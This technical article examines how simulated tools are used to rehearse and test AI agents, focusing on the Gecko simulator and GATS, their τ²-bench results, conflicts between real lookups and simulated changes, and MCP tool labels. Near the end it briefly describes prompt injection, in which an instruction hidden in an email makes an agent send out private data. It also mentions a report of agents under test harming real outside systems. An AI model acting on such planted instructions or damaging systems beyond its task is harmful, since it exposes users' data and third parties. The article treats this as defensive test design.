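If the call passes, a language model writes the tool's response from the specification, the arguments and the task state, which is Gecko's running summary of the session. Another prompt then updates the summary.

A language model turns the customer's request and the company's policy into a checklist, preferably of four to eight items. For a cancellation, one item must be that the agent changed nothing beyond what the customer asked for. After the agent finishes, a judge marks each item using the agent's calls, the responses and the final task state. The judge is prompted to treat the state as the main source of truth, so an error in the state can easily lead to a wrong mark.

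Zhang and colleagues used the agent's own model to simulate the tools, track the state and judge the result, though not to check for senseless values. If GPT-5-mini misreads a refund rule when acting as the agent, it may misread the rule in the same way when judging the result.

### Rehearsing with GATS

The rehearsal procedure is called GATS, short for "grounding agent test-time scaling". (Test-time scaling means spending more computation on a task when the model is used, as opposed to training it further.)

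The agent first attempts the task in Gecko. If the judge finds something wrong, the agent starts again from the same saved state, with its failed attempt and the judge's feedback. Once the judge accepts an attempt, GATS puts it into the agent's prompt as guidance, and the agent does the task again with the benchmark's own tools. Only this last attempt counts towards the score. The prompt includes an instruction for the agent to check any simulated or outdated values with its own calls. If the judge never accepts an attempt, the agent does the task without guidance, as it would have without Gecko.

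In a conversation, the cycle repeats each turn. According to the project page by Zhang and colleagues, GATS copies the results of the real calls back into Gecko at the end of a turn, so the next rehearsal starts from what actually happened.

An analysis of 28 multi-turn BFCL tasks that agents failed on their own but solved with GATS suggests what a rehearsal corrects. The original plan was incomplete in 16 cases, the agent had used wrong arguments in 12, and it had chosen the wrong tool in 9, with some cases in more than one group. An agent can discover from invented data that it forgot a step, but it usually needs the true data to discover that it has the wrong product number.

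### τ²-bench and its hidden databases

The customer-service tasks come from τ²-bench, which was built at the software company Sierra (Barres, Dong and colleagues, *τ²-Bench*, 2025). An agent talks with a customer, played by a language model, and has to follow a written company policy. Its tools are ordinary code that reads and changes a database. Gecko's experiment used two of the benchmark's three domains and left out telecom, where the customer has tools too.

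| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Read-only tools | 6 | 6 |
| State-changing tools | 7 | 6 |
| Tasks in Gecko's experiment | 114 | 50 |

A run succeeds if the database ends in the state the task's author specified and the agent has told the customer everything required. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, so the database should end up unchanged.

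On τ²-bench, neither the agent nor Gecko has direct access to the database, whereas on BFCL Gecko had each task's starting data. If it simulated lookups on τ²-bench, Gecko would have to make up a customer's orders or reservations from little more than the conversation, with almost no chance of producing the right reservation out of 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues therefore let the read-only tools, 6 of 13 in retail and 6 of 12 in airline, run on the benchmark's database during rehearsal. A call to get_order_details returns the stored order, while Gecko simulates a call to cancel_pending_order. They consider this safe because lookups don't change the database.

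The lookups in this experiment are real only in that they use the same data as the final check. The database is itself an imitation of a shop's or an airline's, and no other customer buys the last seat between the rehearsal and the scored attempt. A live reservation system would add the outages and changing prices that made ToolBench's scores hard to reproduce.

### Two rules that cause drift

Gecko's prompt for writing responses requires the model to invent realistic values for records that the task state doesn't contain, "instead of returning not-found or error responses". This is sensible for a rehearsal because almost every record is missing at the start of an all-simulated session, so "not found" replies would stop most rehearsals at the first lookup.

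But the rule hides a common kind of mistake. If a customer misremembers an order number, the shop's real tool reports that no such order exists, and the agent has to ask again or find the order another way. Gecko supplies an order under the wrong number, and the agent carries on. Flight searches have the same problem. An airline with 300 flights will often have none that suits the customer, but Gecko's rule requires it to return one anyway.

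Invented records can also last for the rest of the session. The state-tracking prompt includes an instruction to store them as ground truth when Gecko is making up data, which keeps later responses consistent with them. A later line in the same prompt is an instruction not to track query results, so the model may not always store them. Consistency makes the simulation run more smoothly, but it also removes contradictions that might have revealed that a record was invented.

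The other rule is that Gecko should report a change as successful unless that would contradict something it has already returned, and its prompt says "do not invent conflicts". This guards against a fault that EnvSimBench found, where models rejected valid requests for reasons that weren't in the tool's code. But it also means Gecko will accept some changes the real tool would refuse. For example, if an order has already shipped but the agent never looked it up, nothing in the task state contradicts a cancellation, so Gecko will probably confirm it.

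Running lookups for real removes the first kind of drift but not the second. It may make the second less frequent, because Gecko can reject the cancellation based on a lookup that shows the order as delivered.

One of the airline tasks shows how this could happen. A customer asks to cancel a reservation and says that the airline has already approved it. The policy forbids the cancellation, partly because the booking is more than 24 hours old, so the agent should not change the database. In an all-simulated rehearsal, Gecko has to invent the reservation and might date it to this morning. The agent could then cancel it, and the judge could accept the attempt as guidance for the scored one. In the scored attempt, the agent would have to notice that the real booking date rules out the plan in its prompt.

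In a hybrid rehearsal, the lookup returns the true date. The agent may still try to cancel, and Gecko may still report success, but the judge can now use the date to fail the attempt. The agent can then refuse to cancel on the next try and follow the same plan in the scored attempt.

### What the comparison found

Zhang and colleagues ran each task four times, giving 456 retail runs and 200 airline runs per setup. The table shows success rates for GPT-5-mini, the only model they tested with all tools simulated. The numbers of successful runs follow from the percentages.

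| Rehearsal | Retail | Airline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% (335 runs) | 57.0% (114 runs) | 65.3% |
| All-simulated | 75.2% (343 runs) | 59.5% (119 runs) | 67.4% |
| Hybrid | 78.5% (358 runs) | 65.0% (130 runs) | 71.8% |

All-simulated rehearsal raised the overall score by 2.1 points and hybrid rehearsal raised it by 6.5, so simulating everything gave about a third of the hybrid gain. The proportion was similar in both domains. The overall score is the plain average of the airline and retail scores, which gives each airline task more than twice the weight of a retail task. If every task had equal weight, the gains would be 1.9 and 5.9 points, still a ratio of about a third.

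Because the all-simulated version still beat the baseline, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of GATS doesn't come only from real lookups. They recommend the hybrid version for tasks that depend on exact information from a database, because it did better.

### How much could be chance

Both conclusions rest on small differences. The hybrid setup's lead over the all-simulated one amounts to 15 successful runs out of 456 in retail and 11 out of 200 in airline. A rough standard error for the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent runs, is

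√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For airline, this is √[(0.65 × 0.35 + 0.595 × 0.405)/200], or about 4.8 points. The table gives each difference in percentage points, followed by its standard error.

| Comparison | Retail | Airline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid minus all-simulated | 3.3 ± 2.8 | 5.5 ± 4.8 | 4.4 ± 2.8 |
| All-simulated minus none | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 2.5 ± 4.9 | 2.1 ± 2.9 |
| Hybrid minus none | 5.0 ± 2.8 | 8.0 ± 4.9 | 6.5 ± 2.8 |

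In each domain, the hybrid setup leads the all-simulated one by 1.1 to 1.2 standard errors. Combining the domains raises this to about 1.6. If the two setups were equally good, chance would produce an overall gap at least this large about 12% of the time. The 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 10 points, so the true advantage could be more than twice the measured one, or zero.

The evidence that all-simulated rehearsal helps at all is even weaker, with a gain of only 0.7 standard errors. "About a third" therefore describes only these particular scores, and the true share could be anywhere from none to most of the hybrid gain.

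The calculation treats all the runs as independent, but four runs share each task. Some tasks are probably so easy or so hard that rehearsal makes no difference, which would make the true standard errors for this fixed set of tasks smaller than the formula gives. If 40% of the airline tasks always succeeded in both setups, 20% always failed, and the rest were all equally hard, the standard error would fall from 4.8 to about 3.1 points, and the hybrid lead would be 1.8 standard errors. But generalising to other airline tasks adds uncertainty, because the sample has only 50 tasks, however often each one runs. Comparing the setups task by task would show which effect is larger.

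More runs would also help. On the same assumption of independence, about 13 runs per task instead of four would give an 80% chance of detecting a 4.4-point overall difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The benchmark's simulated customer also adds noise. Barres and colleagues found that it made errors at a rate of 40% in the retail domain, and critical errors at a rate of 12%. If 12% of Gecko's retail runs contained a critical error, that would be about 55 runs per setup, several times the 15-run gap between the hybrid and all-simulated setups. The errors should affect the setups about equally on average, but the number of affected runs could easily differ by a few.

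Some tasks may also have been faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page for the benchmark's first version, reports known problems with the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. τ²-bench may have inherited some of them. Sierra later released a broad set of fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and Barres dates that release to 18 March 2026. Gecko's baseline and hybrid scores were in the February version of the paper, so those runs predate the fixes. A wrong answer key doesn't obviously favour either setup, but it can cause a correct refusal to be scored as a failure.

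The all-simulated scores came in a later revision of the paper. If Zhang and colleagues ran that setup months after the other two, an update to a hosted model could explain part of a gap this small.

### What supports the hybrid setup's lead

The case for hybrid rehearsal over no rehearsal is stronger because GATS with real lookups raised the scores of all four models in both domains.

| Model | Retail, without and with GATS | Airline, without and with GATS |
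|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% → 69.3% | 45.5% → 52.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.5% → 78.5% | 57.0% → 65.0% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 81.6% → 84.6% | 63.0% → 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 85.1% → 88.2% | 72.5% → 76.5% |

If rehearsal made no difference, the probability of eight rises out of eight would be 1 in 256, the same as eight heads in a row. This somewhat overstates the evidence because the comparisons share the same tasks, but chance is still a poor explanation.

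Part of the gain could come from extra computation, regardless of what the tools return. In the airline domain, GATS used about 238,000 tokens (units of text) per task, three times as many as GPT-5-mini alone. Zhang and colleagues compared GATS with three other methods that use more computation but not Gecko. Reflexion, in which an agent learns from written comments on its earlier attempts, reached 60.0%. Self-refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, reached 59.0%, and choosing the best of three attempts reached 58.5%.

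All-simulated GATS scored 59.5%, in the middle of this group, so its small gain over the baseline is little evidence that the simulated tools helped, as opposed to the additional attempts. Only hybrid GATS, at 65.0%, stands out from the other methods, and it is just one standard error above Reflexion.

Outside evidence supports the hybrid's advantage more strongly than the experiment's own statistics do. In the WebShop experiment by Li and colleagues, using real search results closed nearly all of the gap between the simulated shop and the original, an effect far too large to be noise. Gecko's result is in the same direction, on tasks that require simulating many more changes.

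### Better information or less drift

Even if the 4.4-point lead is real, it could have more than one cause, because a hybrid rehearsal shows the agent real records before the scored attempt.

A customer with five orders might ask to return "the lamp". In a hybrid rehearsal, the agent searches the actual orders and finds the one with the lamp, so the guidance for the scored attempt contains the right order number. An agent that rehearsed on invented orders has to search again during the scored attempt. Having the number would help even if the simulated changes were useless and the agent learned nothing about planning from the rehearsal.

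Accurate lookups could also improve the rehearsal itself. The agent practises on the case it will face, and the judge compares its actions with the true booking date and fare. The lead would then come from better feedback, which is closer to what "less drift" suggests. We can't tell from the final scores how much of the lead comes from better feedback and how much from the head start.

The head start may be small, because the agent has the same lookup tools in the scored attempt and is told to check what it learned. A direct test would remove all names, numbers and dates from the guidance after a hybrid rehearsal and keep only the sequence of steps. If hybrid rehearsal still beat all-simulated rehearsal, the advantage would have to come mostly from better plans. Another test would let the agent look up whatever it liked before the scored attempt, with no simulated changes and no judge. If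 the agent did as well this way as with hybrid GATS, simulating the changes would have added nothing.

Much of the gain from GATS on BFCL seems to depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing Gecko's parts one at a time. With GPT-4o as the agent, GATS raised the score on multi-turn tasks from 61.0% to 72.0%. The score was 70.5% without the argument checks and 68.0% without the state tracker. It fell to 61.5% when they replaced the judge's feedback with a trivial rule that counted any attempt containing a tool call as a success, even though the agent still practised with the simulated tools.

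That experiment can't show that the simulated responses are unimportant, because the judge relies on them, and with the trivial rule the agent rarely gets a second try. The score fell from 72.0% to 69.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the responses, and to 68.0% when it tracked the state. But a method can evidently owe most of its success to good feedback on the agent's plan, and its score is then a poor measure of how closely its tools match real ones.

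### From a rehearsal to a test

Simulator errors do less harm in a rehearsal than in a test. If Gecko returns a made-up fare during rehearsal, the agent can look up the real one before the scored attempt, as its prompt instructs. In a test on simulated tools, the simulator session is itself the scored attempt, and no later attempt with better tools follows. Drift that lowered GPT-5-mini's score by a few points when it occurred in rehearsal could therefore lower scores more in a test.

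Zhang and colleagues say that errors don't build up from one turn to the next in GATS, because the real tools run at the end of every turn and correct the task state. Errors can still accumulate within a single turn. A hybrid test would lose this end-of-turn correction because its state-changing tools never run for real, so a wrong refund in the second turn would remain uncorrected in the tenth.

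Measuring how faithfully Gecko tests agents would require comparing its verdicts with the benchmark's on the same actions. A tester could let an agent finish a τ²-bench task in Gecko, record the judge's verdict, then run the same calls on the benchmark's own tools and check the resulting database. Doing this with real lookups and again with simulated ones would show directly whether real lookups lead to fewer wrong verdicts.

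The closest check in the paper is of the judge on BFCL. Simulated results lowered the share of successes the judge recognised from 96.7% to 91.3%, while the share of failures it caught stayed at 87.5%.

The average does not show this. GPT-4o solves 61% of these tasks by the official count. If 61% of the solutions in the check are also correct, the judge would pass 60.6% of them with simulated tools (0.61 × 0.913 + 0.39 × 0.125) and 63.9% with real tools. The overall score would be more accurate with simulated tools because the extra false failures happen to offset the false passes, but the judge would get more individual solutions wrong. With either set of tools, about 8% of the solutions it passed would be wrong.

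An all-simulated test on τ²-bench would probably have higher error rates than these. BFCL provides the starting data, so the 5.4-point loss in recognised successes must come mainly from wrong logic in the simulator. On τ²-bench, missing data would cause further errors. The equal rates for failures also offer only limited reassurance, because a simulator that normally confirms changes is most likely to hide a failure when the real tool would have refused the request, and an overall percentage doesn't show how often such requests occurred.

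Zhang and colleagues list missing data among Gecko's limitations, which is why they suggest the hybrid setup. They also note that Gecko handles only tools that return text, so it can't simulate one that downloads a video.

### Lookups after a simulated change

If the agent cancels an order in the hybrid setup and then calls get_order_details, the cancellation exists only in Gecko's task state, while the lookup goes to the benchmark's database. The lookup will therefore show the order as still pending unless Gecko adjusts the result. The paper's account of the hybrid setup doesn't specify whether it does. The paper does describe separate sessions, but these keep the simulated state of one attempt or client from mixing with another's.

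GATS limits how long such a contradiction can last. At the end of the turn, the agent makes the change with the benchmark's own tool, and from then on the database and Gecko can agree. In a hybrid test, the change never reaches the database, so the agent's lookups would show the order as pending for the rest of the conversation.

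## A booking session: when a real lookup contradicts a simulated change

In a read-after-write conflict, a real lookup contradicts an earlier simulated change, as with the cancelled order that still shows as pending. The session below is an invented example.

The session uses booking QX4T7M again, a trip from Lisbon to Oslo on a fare that refunds only the €38 airport tax. The customer, number C-118, also has a trip to Porto. She asks the agent to cancel the Oslo trip and then tell her which trips she has left. The two lookup tools query the airline's database, while a language model simulates cancel_booking and keeps a record of the changes it has confirmed.

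### The session, call by call

| Call | Response | Real database afterwards | Simulator's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. get_booking("QX4T7M"), real | Confirmed, €38 refundable | Oslo confirmed, Porto confirmed | Empty |
| 2. cancel_booking("QX4T7M"), simulated | Cancelled, €38 refunded | Oslo confirmed, Porto confirmed | Oslo cancelled, €38 refund |
| 3. get_customer("C-118"), real | Oslo confirmed, Porto confirmed | Oslo confirmed, Porto confirmed | Oslo cancelled, €38 refund |
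| 4. cancel_booking("QX4T7M") again, simulated | An error or a second success | Oslo confirmed, Porto confirmed | Oslo cancelled, €38 or €76 refund |

Each of the first three responses would pass if checked on its own, and the fault appears only when they are read together. Call 2 returns what the airline's own system would have returned, and call 3 returns what is in the database.

After call 3, the agent has a confirmation of the cancellation and a newer record that still shows the booking as confirmed. Neither response shows which one is simulated, so the agent would sensibly conclude that the cancellation failed. Real booking systems can briefly look like this too, for example when a lookup reads a copy of the database that hasn't been updated yet. With a real system, the agent could wait and look again, but here the booking will stay confirmed however long it waits.

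If the agent tries again, as in call 4, a simulator that checks its record will return an error such as "already cancelled", which the next real lookup will contradict. A simulator that doesn't check may confirm a second cancellation and refund another €38. Either way, the agent can keep alternating between lookups and cancellations until it reaches the test's step limit.

The agent might instead tell the customer that the cancellation failed and she still has both trips. That is an honest report given the evidence, but it is wrong within the test, where the simulated cancellation succeeded. Or the agent could reply that only Porto is left. The test's author wanted this reply, but the agent can only give it by ignoring the lookup, its most recent evidence, which would be a bad habit in an agent that handles real bookings.

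### How a grader would score the run

The obvious check is to read the airline's database at the end of the session, as τ²-bench does with its own. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), τ²-bench gets the correct final state by replaying the correct actions on a fresh copy of its database.

This check would be useless in a hybrid test because the agent's changes never reach the database. Every task that requires a change would fail, however well the agent did, and every task in which the agent should change nothing would pass, even if the agent had wrongly cancelled a booking.

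The grader therefore has to use the simulator's record or the conversation. The next table shows how it would probably judge four versions of the session using each one.

| What the agent does after call 2 | Check of the simulator's record | Judge that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Skips call 3 and answers from the conversation so far | Pass | Pass if it knows about Porto |
| Makes call 3 and says that only Porto is left | Pass | May fail it for contradicting the lookup |
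| Makes call 3 and says that the cancellation failed | Pass | Fail if the judge has the expected answer, otherwise perhaps a pass |
| Makes call 3, cancels again and triggers a second refund | Fail | Probably a fail |

The contradiction affects only agents that look again after making a change. This is a serious flaw in the test because looking again is often the right thing to do, for example after a payment has timed out. Suppose two agents would each handle 90% of cancellations correctly with real tools, but only the second checks its work. If the contradiction makes the second agent fail a third of the cancellations it would otherwise get right, it scores 60% (0.9 × 2/3) in the hybrid test. The first still scores 90%, so a tester who trusted these scores would deploy the agent that never checks.

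### When a real lookup stays safe

In the notation used earlier, a lookup b that follows a simulated change a returns O(s, b), the response from the unchanged data, but it should return O(T(s, a), b). The lookup is safe if the two responses are equal.

A tester can rarely calculate both, so a simpler rule is more useful: no lookup may depend on a record after a simulated change to it. Call 3 breaks this rule. If the customer had asked about her other trips before cancelling, every lookup would have come before the change and the session would have been safe.

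The rule is slightly stricter than it needs to be, because a lookup may not show the part of a record that changed. A sample customer record from τ-bench, τ²-bench's 2024 predecessor, lists the customer's reservations only by number. According to *GRADUS* (2026), τ²-bench's cancellation tool sets the reservation's status to cancelled and adds a negative entry for each original payment. A customer lookup would therefore probably return the same list before and after a cancellation. The conflict would appear only when the agent looked up the reservation.

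It is harder to know everything the real tool would have changed. GRADUS also notes that τ²-bench's tool does not change the number of available seats, so a flight search after a cancellation is safe there. If an airline's system did free the seat, the search results would depend on the cancellation. In business software with thousands of hidden rules, like the ServiceNow environment in *World of Workflows*, a tester may not have a complete list of what a change affects.

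A tester could run the test anyway and set aside every session in which a real lookup followed a simulated change to the same record. This catches the obvious conflicts, but it removes the sessions of careful agents more often than those of careless agents, so the remaining scores are still biased.

The surest way to satisfy the rule is to allow no changes at all. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), which asks agents questions about a simulated company's records, offers roughly 290 tools in a scenario, none of which can modify data. Its developers chose this so that no run could alter the records used to grade a later question. This design works well for research tasks, but it can't test whether an agent cancels the right booking.

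### Laying a ledger of changes over real responses

One repair keeps the lookups real and corrects their responses. The test software records each simulated change as an entry in a ledger, such as "QX4T7M: status cancelled, refund €38". Whenever a real lookup returns that booking, the software replaces the old fields before the agent reads them. In call 3, it would find the Oslo trip in the customer's list and change its status to cancelled.

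Linux's OverlayFS, which container software commonly uses, does something similar with files. It leaves the original files untouched and stores changes in a layer above them. A program that opens a changed file gets the new version, and a marker hides any deleted file. This works well because programs open files by name, so the system can identify which entry to replace.

Gecko and other simulators that keep a running record of changes already have most of what a ledger needs. For a single booking, the correction takes a few lines of code and no language model, so it should be reliable as long as the simulated change is right.

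Searches are much harder. Suppose the cancellation frees the last seat on the Oslo flight, and the agent then searches for the ten cheapest flights with a free seat. The real search leaves out the Oslo flight because it is still full in the database. The ledger would have to add the flight in the right place, with the right price and times, and drop the tenth result. If a change removes a result instead, the ledger would have to find the eleventh-cheapest flight to complete the list.

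Summary figures cause a different problem, because correcting them can require data the tool doesn't return. If a report tool returns 412 confirmed bookings for the month, the ledger should change the count to 411, provided it has enough information to determine that the Oslo trip was included. Removing a booking that cost x changes an average price m over n bookings to (nm − x)/(n − 1), so the ledger needs n, which the tool may not return. If the cancelled booking was the most expensive, the ledger can't correct the maximum price, because the response doesn't include the second-highest price.

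A ledger is therefore a good fix for tools that fetch one record by its number. For searches and totals, the software would have to rerun the query on changed data, so it would need a copy of the data.

### Running everything on a disposable copy

If the tester has a copy of the database and the software that runs on it, the agent can make real changes to the copy, and the tester can delete it afterwards. Call 2 then changes the copy and call 3 reads from it, so searches and totals are right without any correction. The final state is also real, so the grader can use it. τ²-bench does this with a small invented airline instead of a large real one.

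This repair makes the hybrid setup largely unnecessary and is probably the best choice where it is practical. But often there is nothing to copy, which is partly why Dialpad's *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* used simulated tools. Testers also don't control an outside company's booking system.

The tester also has to restore the copy before every run and refresh it as the real system changes. If the copy contains real customers' data, someone has to protect or mask it. Masking can damage the test, for example by giving the same passenger different names in two bookings.

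A copy of the airline's software also leaves out any outside services the software uses, which may include an email service for confirmations and a payment company for refunds. The tester has to disconnect these services and simulate them, so a real lookup can again contradict a simulated change. If the agent checks the payment company's real system for the €38 refund, it will find none.

### Rolling changes back afterwards

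A database transaction groups several changes and makes them permanent only when the program commits them. Until then, lookups within the transaction include the changes, and the program can discard them all with a rollback. If the whole booking session ran in one transaction, call 3 would show the Oslo booking as cancelled, and a rollback at the end would restore it.

The tester needs control of the database connection, because an airline's booking tool normally commits each cancellation before it replies. By the time the agent reads "cancelled", the change can no longer be rolled back. Keeping a transaction open for a whole customer conversation, which can last ten minutes, may also stop anyone else from changing the same booking.

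A rollback cannot undo changes outside the database. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Even a successful reversal may come too late, for example if a supplier has already acted on an offer that the agent later withdraws.

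Some systems for agents in live use therefore delay the change. According to Trofimov and Novikov, Atomix and Cordon both hold back certain effects until it is clear that the agent's task will go ahead. These systems depend on someone describing each tool correctly, for example whether it is safe to repeat. A tester could protect the real data by holding changes in the same way and never releasing them. But a queued cancellation, like a simulated one, hasn't reached the database, so an unadjusted lookup would still show Oslo as confirmed.

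Trofimov and Novikov also mention tools with a "dry run", which calculates what a call would do without doing it. In a hybrid test, the airline's own code would work out the €38 refund, so the simulator couldn't apply the wrong rule. The tester would still need a ledger or something similar for later lookups.

### Giving the simulator the real response

The last repair sends each real response through the simulator. In call 3, the software would fetch the customer's real record, give it to the language model with the list of simulated changes, and ask for the response the agent should receive. The model can handle nested lists and unfamiliar formats without special code for each tool. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation goes further by letting the simulator consult real systems itself.

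The drawback is that a language model now rewrites real data. The large models in EnvSimBench made mistakes in lookup responses even when they had the complete data. Some of those mistakes were only in formatting, and copying a record with one changed field is an easier task, but the model could still introduce a wrong fare. A tester can reduce this risk by leaving responses unaltered until the first simulated change, and after that rewriting only those that mention a changed record. Searches remain a problem because the model can't restore a flight that the real search left out unless it can make further lookups.

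Real records can also make a simulator too strict. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the policy in τ²-bench's airline tasks states twice that the booking system doesn't check whether a cancellation meets the rules. The real tool will therefore accept a forbidden cancellation, so the agent must refuse it. A language model simulating the tool may reject the request if it has the booking date and knows the policy, preventing a careless agent from making a mistake that the real tool would have allowed.

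Simulating the lookups as well doesn't automatically prevent conflicts. *Tool Simulation*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes simulated tools that share a history of calls, so that a room sensor can reflect an earlier change to the heating. By default, the history keeps only the 20 most recent calls, but every prompt includes the description of the starting state. If the agent cancels a booking in call 2 and then makes 20 more calls, the prompt no longer includes the cancellation but still describes the booking as confirmed, so the next lookup may well return it as confirmed. A tester can prevent this by raising the limit.

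### How testers sort tools

A hybrid test also depends on sorting the tools correctly. A state-changing tool that runs for real by mistake can cancel someone's flight, and a lookup sent to the simulator by mistake gives the agent invented data. A person can sort a small set of tools by reading their code. τ²-bench's code labels lookup tools as READ and state-changing tools as WRITE, and Gecko made its own split. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* intercepted every WRITE call by changing a single method that all calls pass through. A hybrid test could separate real calls from simulated ones at the same point.

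Testers who work with hundreds of tools from other companies need labels that a program can read. The web has long had one. RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, defines a request method as "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. The standard still allows side effects, such as a log entry or a charge to an advertiser when someone clicks an ad. The label covers only what the client requests, so testers, who need to know everything the server will do, can't rely on it alone.

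The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four labels of its own. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives their meanings and default values.

| Label | What it describes | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
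| openWorldHint | It deals with systems outside its own domain | True |

Only the first label determines whether a hybrid test sends a call to a real tool or a simulated one. The third would help with call 4, since a cancellation tool that is safe to repeat shouldn't pay a second refund.

The defaults treat every unlabelled tool as one that can change data, so a program that follows them sends all such tools to the simulator. That protects the real data, but it also simulates any unlabelled read-only tools, which the hybrid setup is meant to keep real. In a random draw of servers (programs that offer sets of tools) from MCP's official registry, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. A test that relied on labels would simulate every tool on those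 122 servers.

Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on the registry's reachable servers and found only 26.0% without labels. But one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools counted and labelled every one of its own. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share was 47.2%, much closer to the result of the random draw.

### How often the labels are wrong

MCP's labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so the standard requires programs to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tester who runs a tool for real because of its label is relying on the server to have labeled it correctly.

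The closest measurement of false labels is in *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). About 5.4% of the destructive tools flagged by an automatic search were labeled read-only or non-destructive. Including the tools that the search missed raises the share to at least 10.6%. These figures probably overstate the danger to a hybrid test, because a tool labeled non-destructive but not read-only would still go to the simulator.

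Written descriptions can mislead too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used language models to compare 17,030 tools' descriptions with their code. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (11.2%). Most of these tools did less than described, or something different. In about 470 of them (24.8% of the mismatches, or 2.8% of all the tools checked), the main problem was a side effect missing from the description, such as changing stored data, sending data elsewhere or using a lot of computing power.

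The true number of mismatches may be lower. On 400 real tools checked by hand, the method found 192 of 197 mismatches but also flagged 8 of the 203 tools whose descriptions were accurate. If the same error rates held for all 17,030 tools, about 8% would have a real mismatch. But Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main problem, so some tools with hidden side effects are in other categories.

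Even at 2.8%, a test with 30 tools would have a 57% chance of including at least one such tool if they were spread evenly (1 − 0.972^30). They are probably clustered, since 183 of the 2,214 servers accounted for 60% of all mismatches. A test may therefore include none if it uses a few well-maintained servers, or several if it uses a bad one.

### Lookups that leave a trace

Some tools fit neither category well, even when labeled accurately. Opening an email usually marks it as read. If the agent does this in a real mailbox, the owner may miss the message, and later searches for unread mail won't find it. The email protocol IMAP lets a program fetch a message without marking it as read, and testers should use this option where it exists. Otherwise the tool changes state, and testers should simulate it or run it on a copy of the mailbox.

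Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. For most tests this hardly matters, because no later lookup depends on those records. But if another tool recommends destinations based on the history, test queries will change which destinations it offers a real customer. The tester has to decide which changes are small enough to ignore, and that depends on the other tools in the session.

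Lookups can also cost money. If a search service charges for each call, an agent that repeats its searches can run up a bill even though every tool is read-only. A spending limit or a cache of earlier responses is usually enough to control this without simulating the tool.

Leaks of private text are more serious. A web search changes nothing on the airline's system, but the agent may put a passenger's name and illness into the search terms, which go to an outside company. One tool in Shi and colleagues' study was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an external service. Simulating every state-changing tool does not prevent either leak, because both happen through calls that look like lookups.

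According to the Model Context Protocol post, whether a tool that searches emails is dangerous depends on the agent's other tools. The risk arises when an agent has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. An instruction hidden in an email can then cause the model to send out what it has read. A hybrid test can meet all three conditions even if its only real tools are lookups. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents under test had already harmed real outside systems.

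The openWorldHint label can help a tester identify tools that interact with outside systems, but it can't block them. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) wherever someone needs a guarantee. For a hybrid test, this means allowing connections only to the systems the lookups need and using invented customers whenever the agent can also search the web.

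### SQL and the shell

General-purpose tools are the hardest to classify as read-only or state-changing because their effect depends on their arguments. A database tool that accepts any SQL statement can read a booking with SELECT or remove it with DELETE. A shell tool can list files or erase them. Both tools are state-changing under the definition used here, since a read-only tool must leave the data unchanged whatever its arguments. But if every SQL call is simulated, the agent loses access to the real data, and that access is the main benefit of the hybrid setup.

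A tester can sort individual calls, rather than whole tools, into reads and writes. Checking whether a statement begins with SELECT is a start, but in many databases a SELECT can run a stored function that changes data. Connecting through a read-only account is safer, because the database then refuses any change. The test software can send the refused statement to the simulator. A tool's description can't replace this restriction. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as running SQL "safely" on a salaries database that accepted any statement and committed the result.

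Read-only permissions protect the data but don't resolve the conflict, because a real SELECT still returns the deleted rows after a simulated DELETE. Many SQL queries are also searches or totals, which a ledger handles worst. With the shell, even separating reads from writes is unreliable, because a command can start a script whose effects aren't visible in the command. A disposable copy is better for both tools and usually practical, since a tester can set up a small database or a container of files and discard it after the run.

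### Choosing tool by tool in Google's ADK

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets testers set up the hybrid split. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes an experimental feature that intercepts an agent's calls before they reach the tools. The tester lists the tools to simulate, and any tool not on the list runs for real. When the agent calls a listed tool, the software first checks for a prepared response or error that matches the arguments. If there is none, a language model can write a response from the tool's specification and the session so far.

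Listing cancel_booking but neither lookup would reproduce the constructed session, including the conflict. The agent would receive the real get_customer response unchanged, with the Oslo booking still confirmed.

MCP treats a tool without a label as state-changing, but ADK runs a tool for real unless the tester lists it for simulation. If the tester forgot to list cancel_booking, the agent's calls to it would cancel actual bookings. A tester could avoid this by building the list automatically from every tool that a person hasn't approved as read-only.

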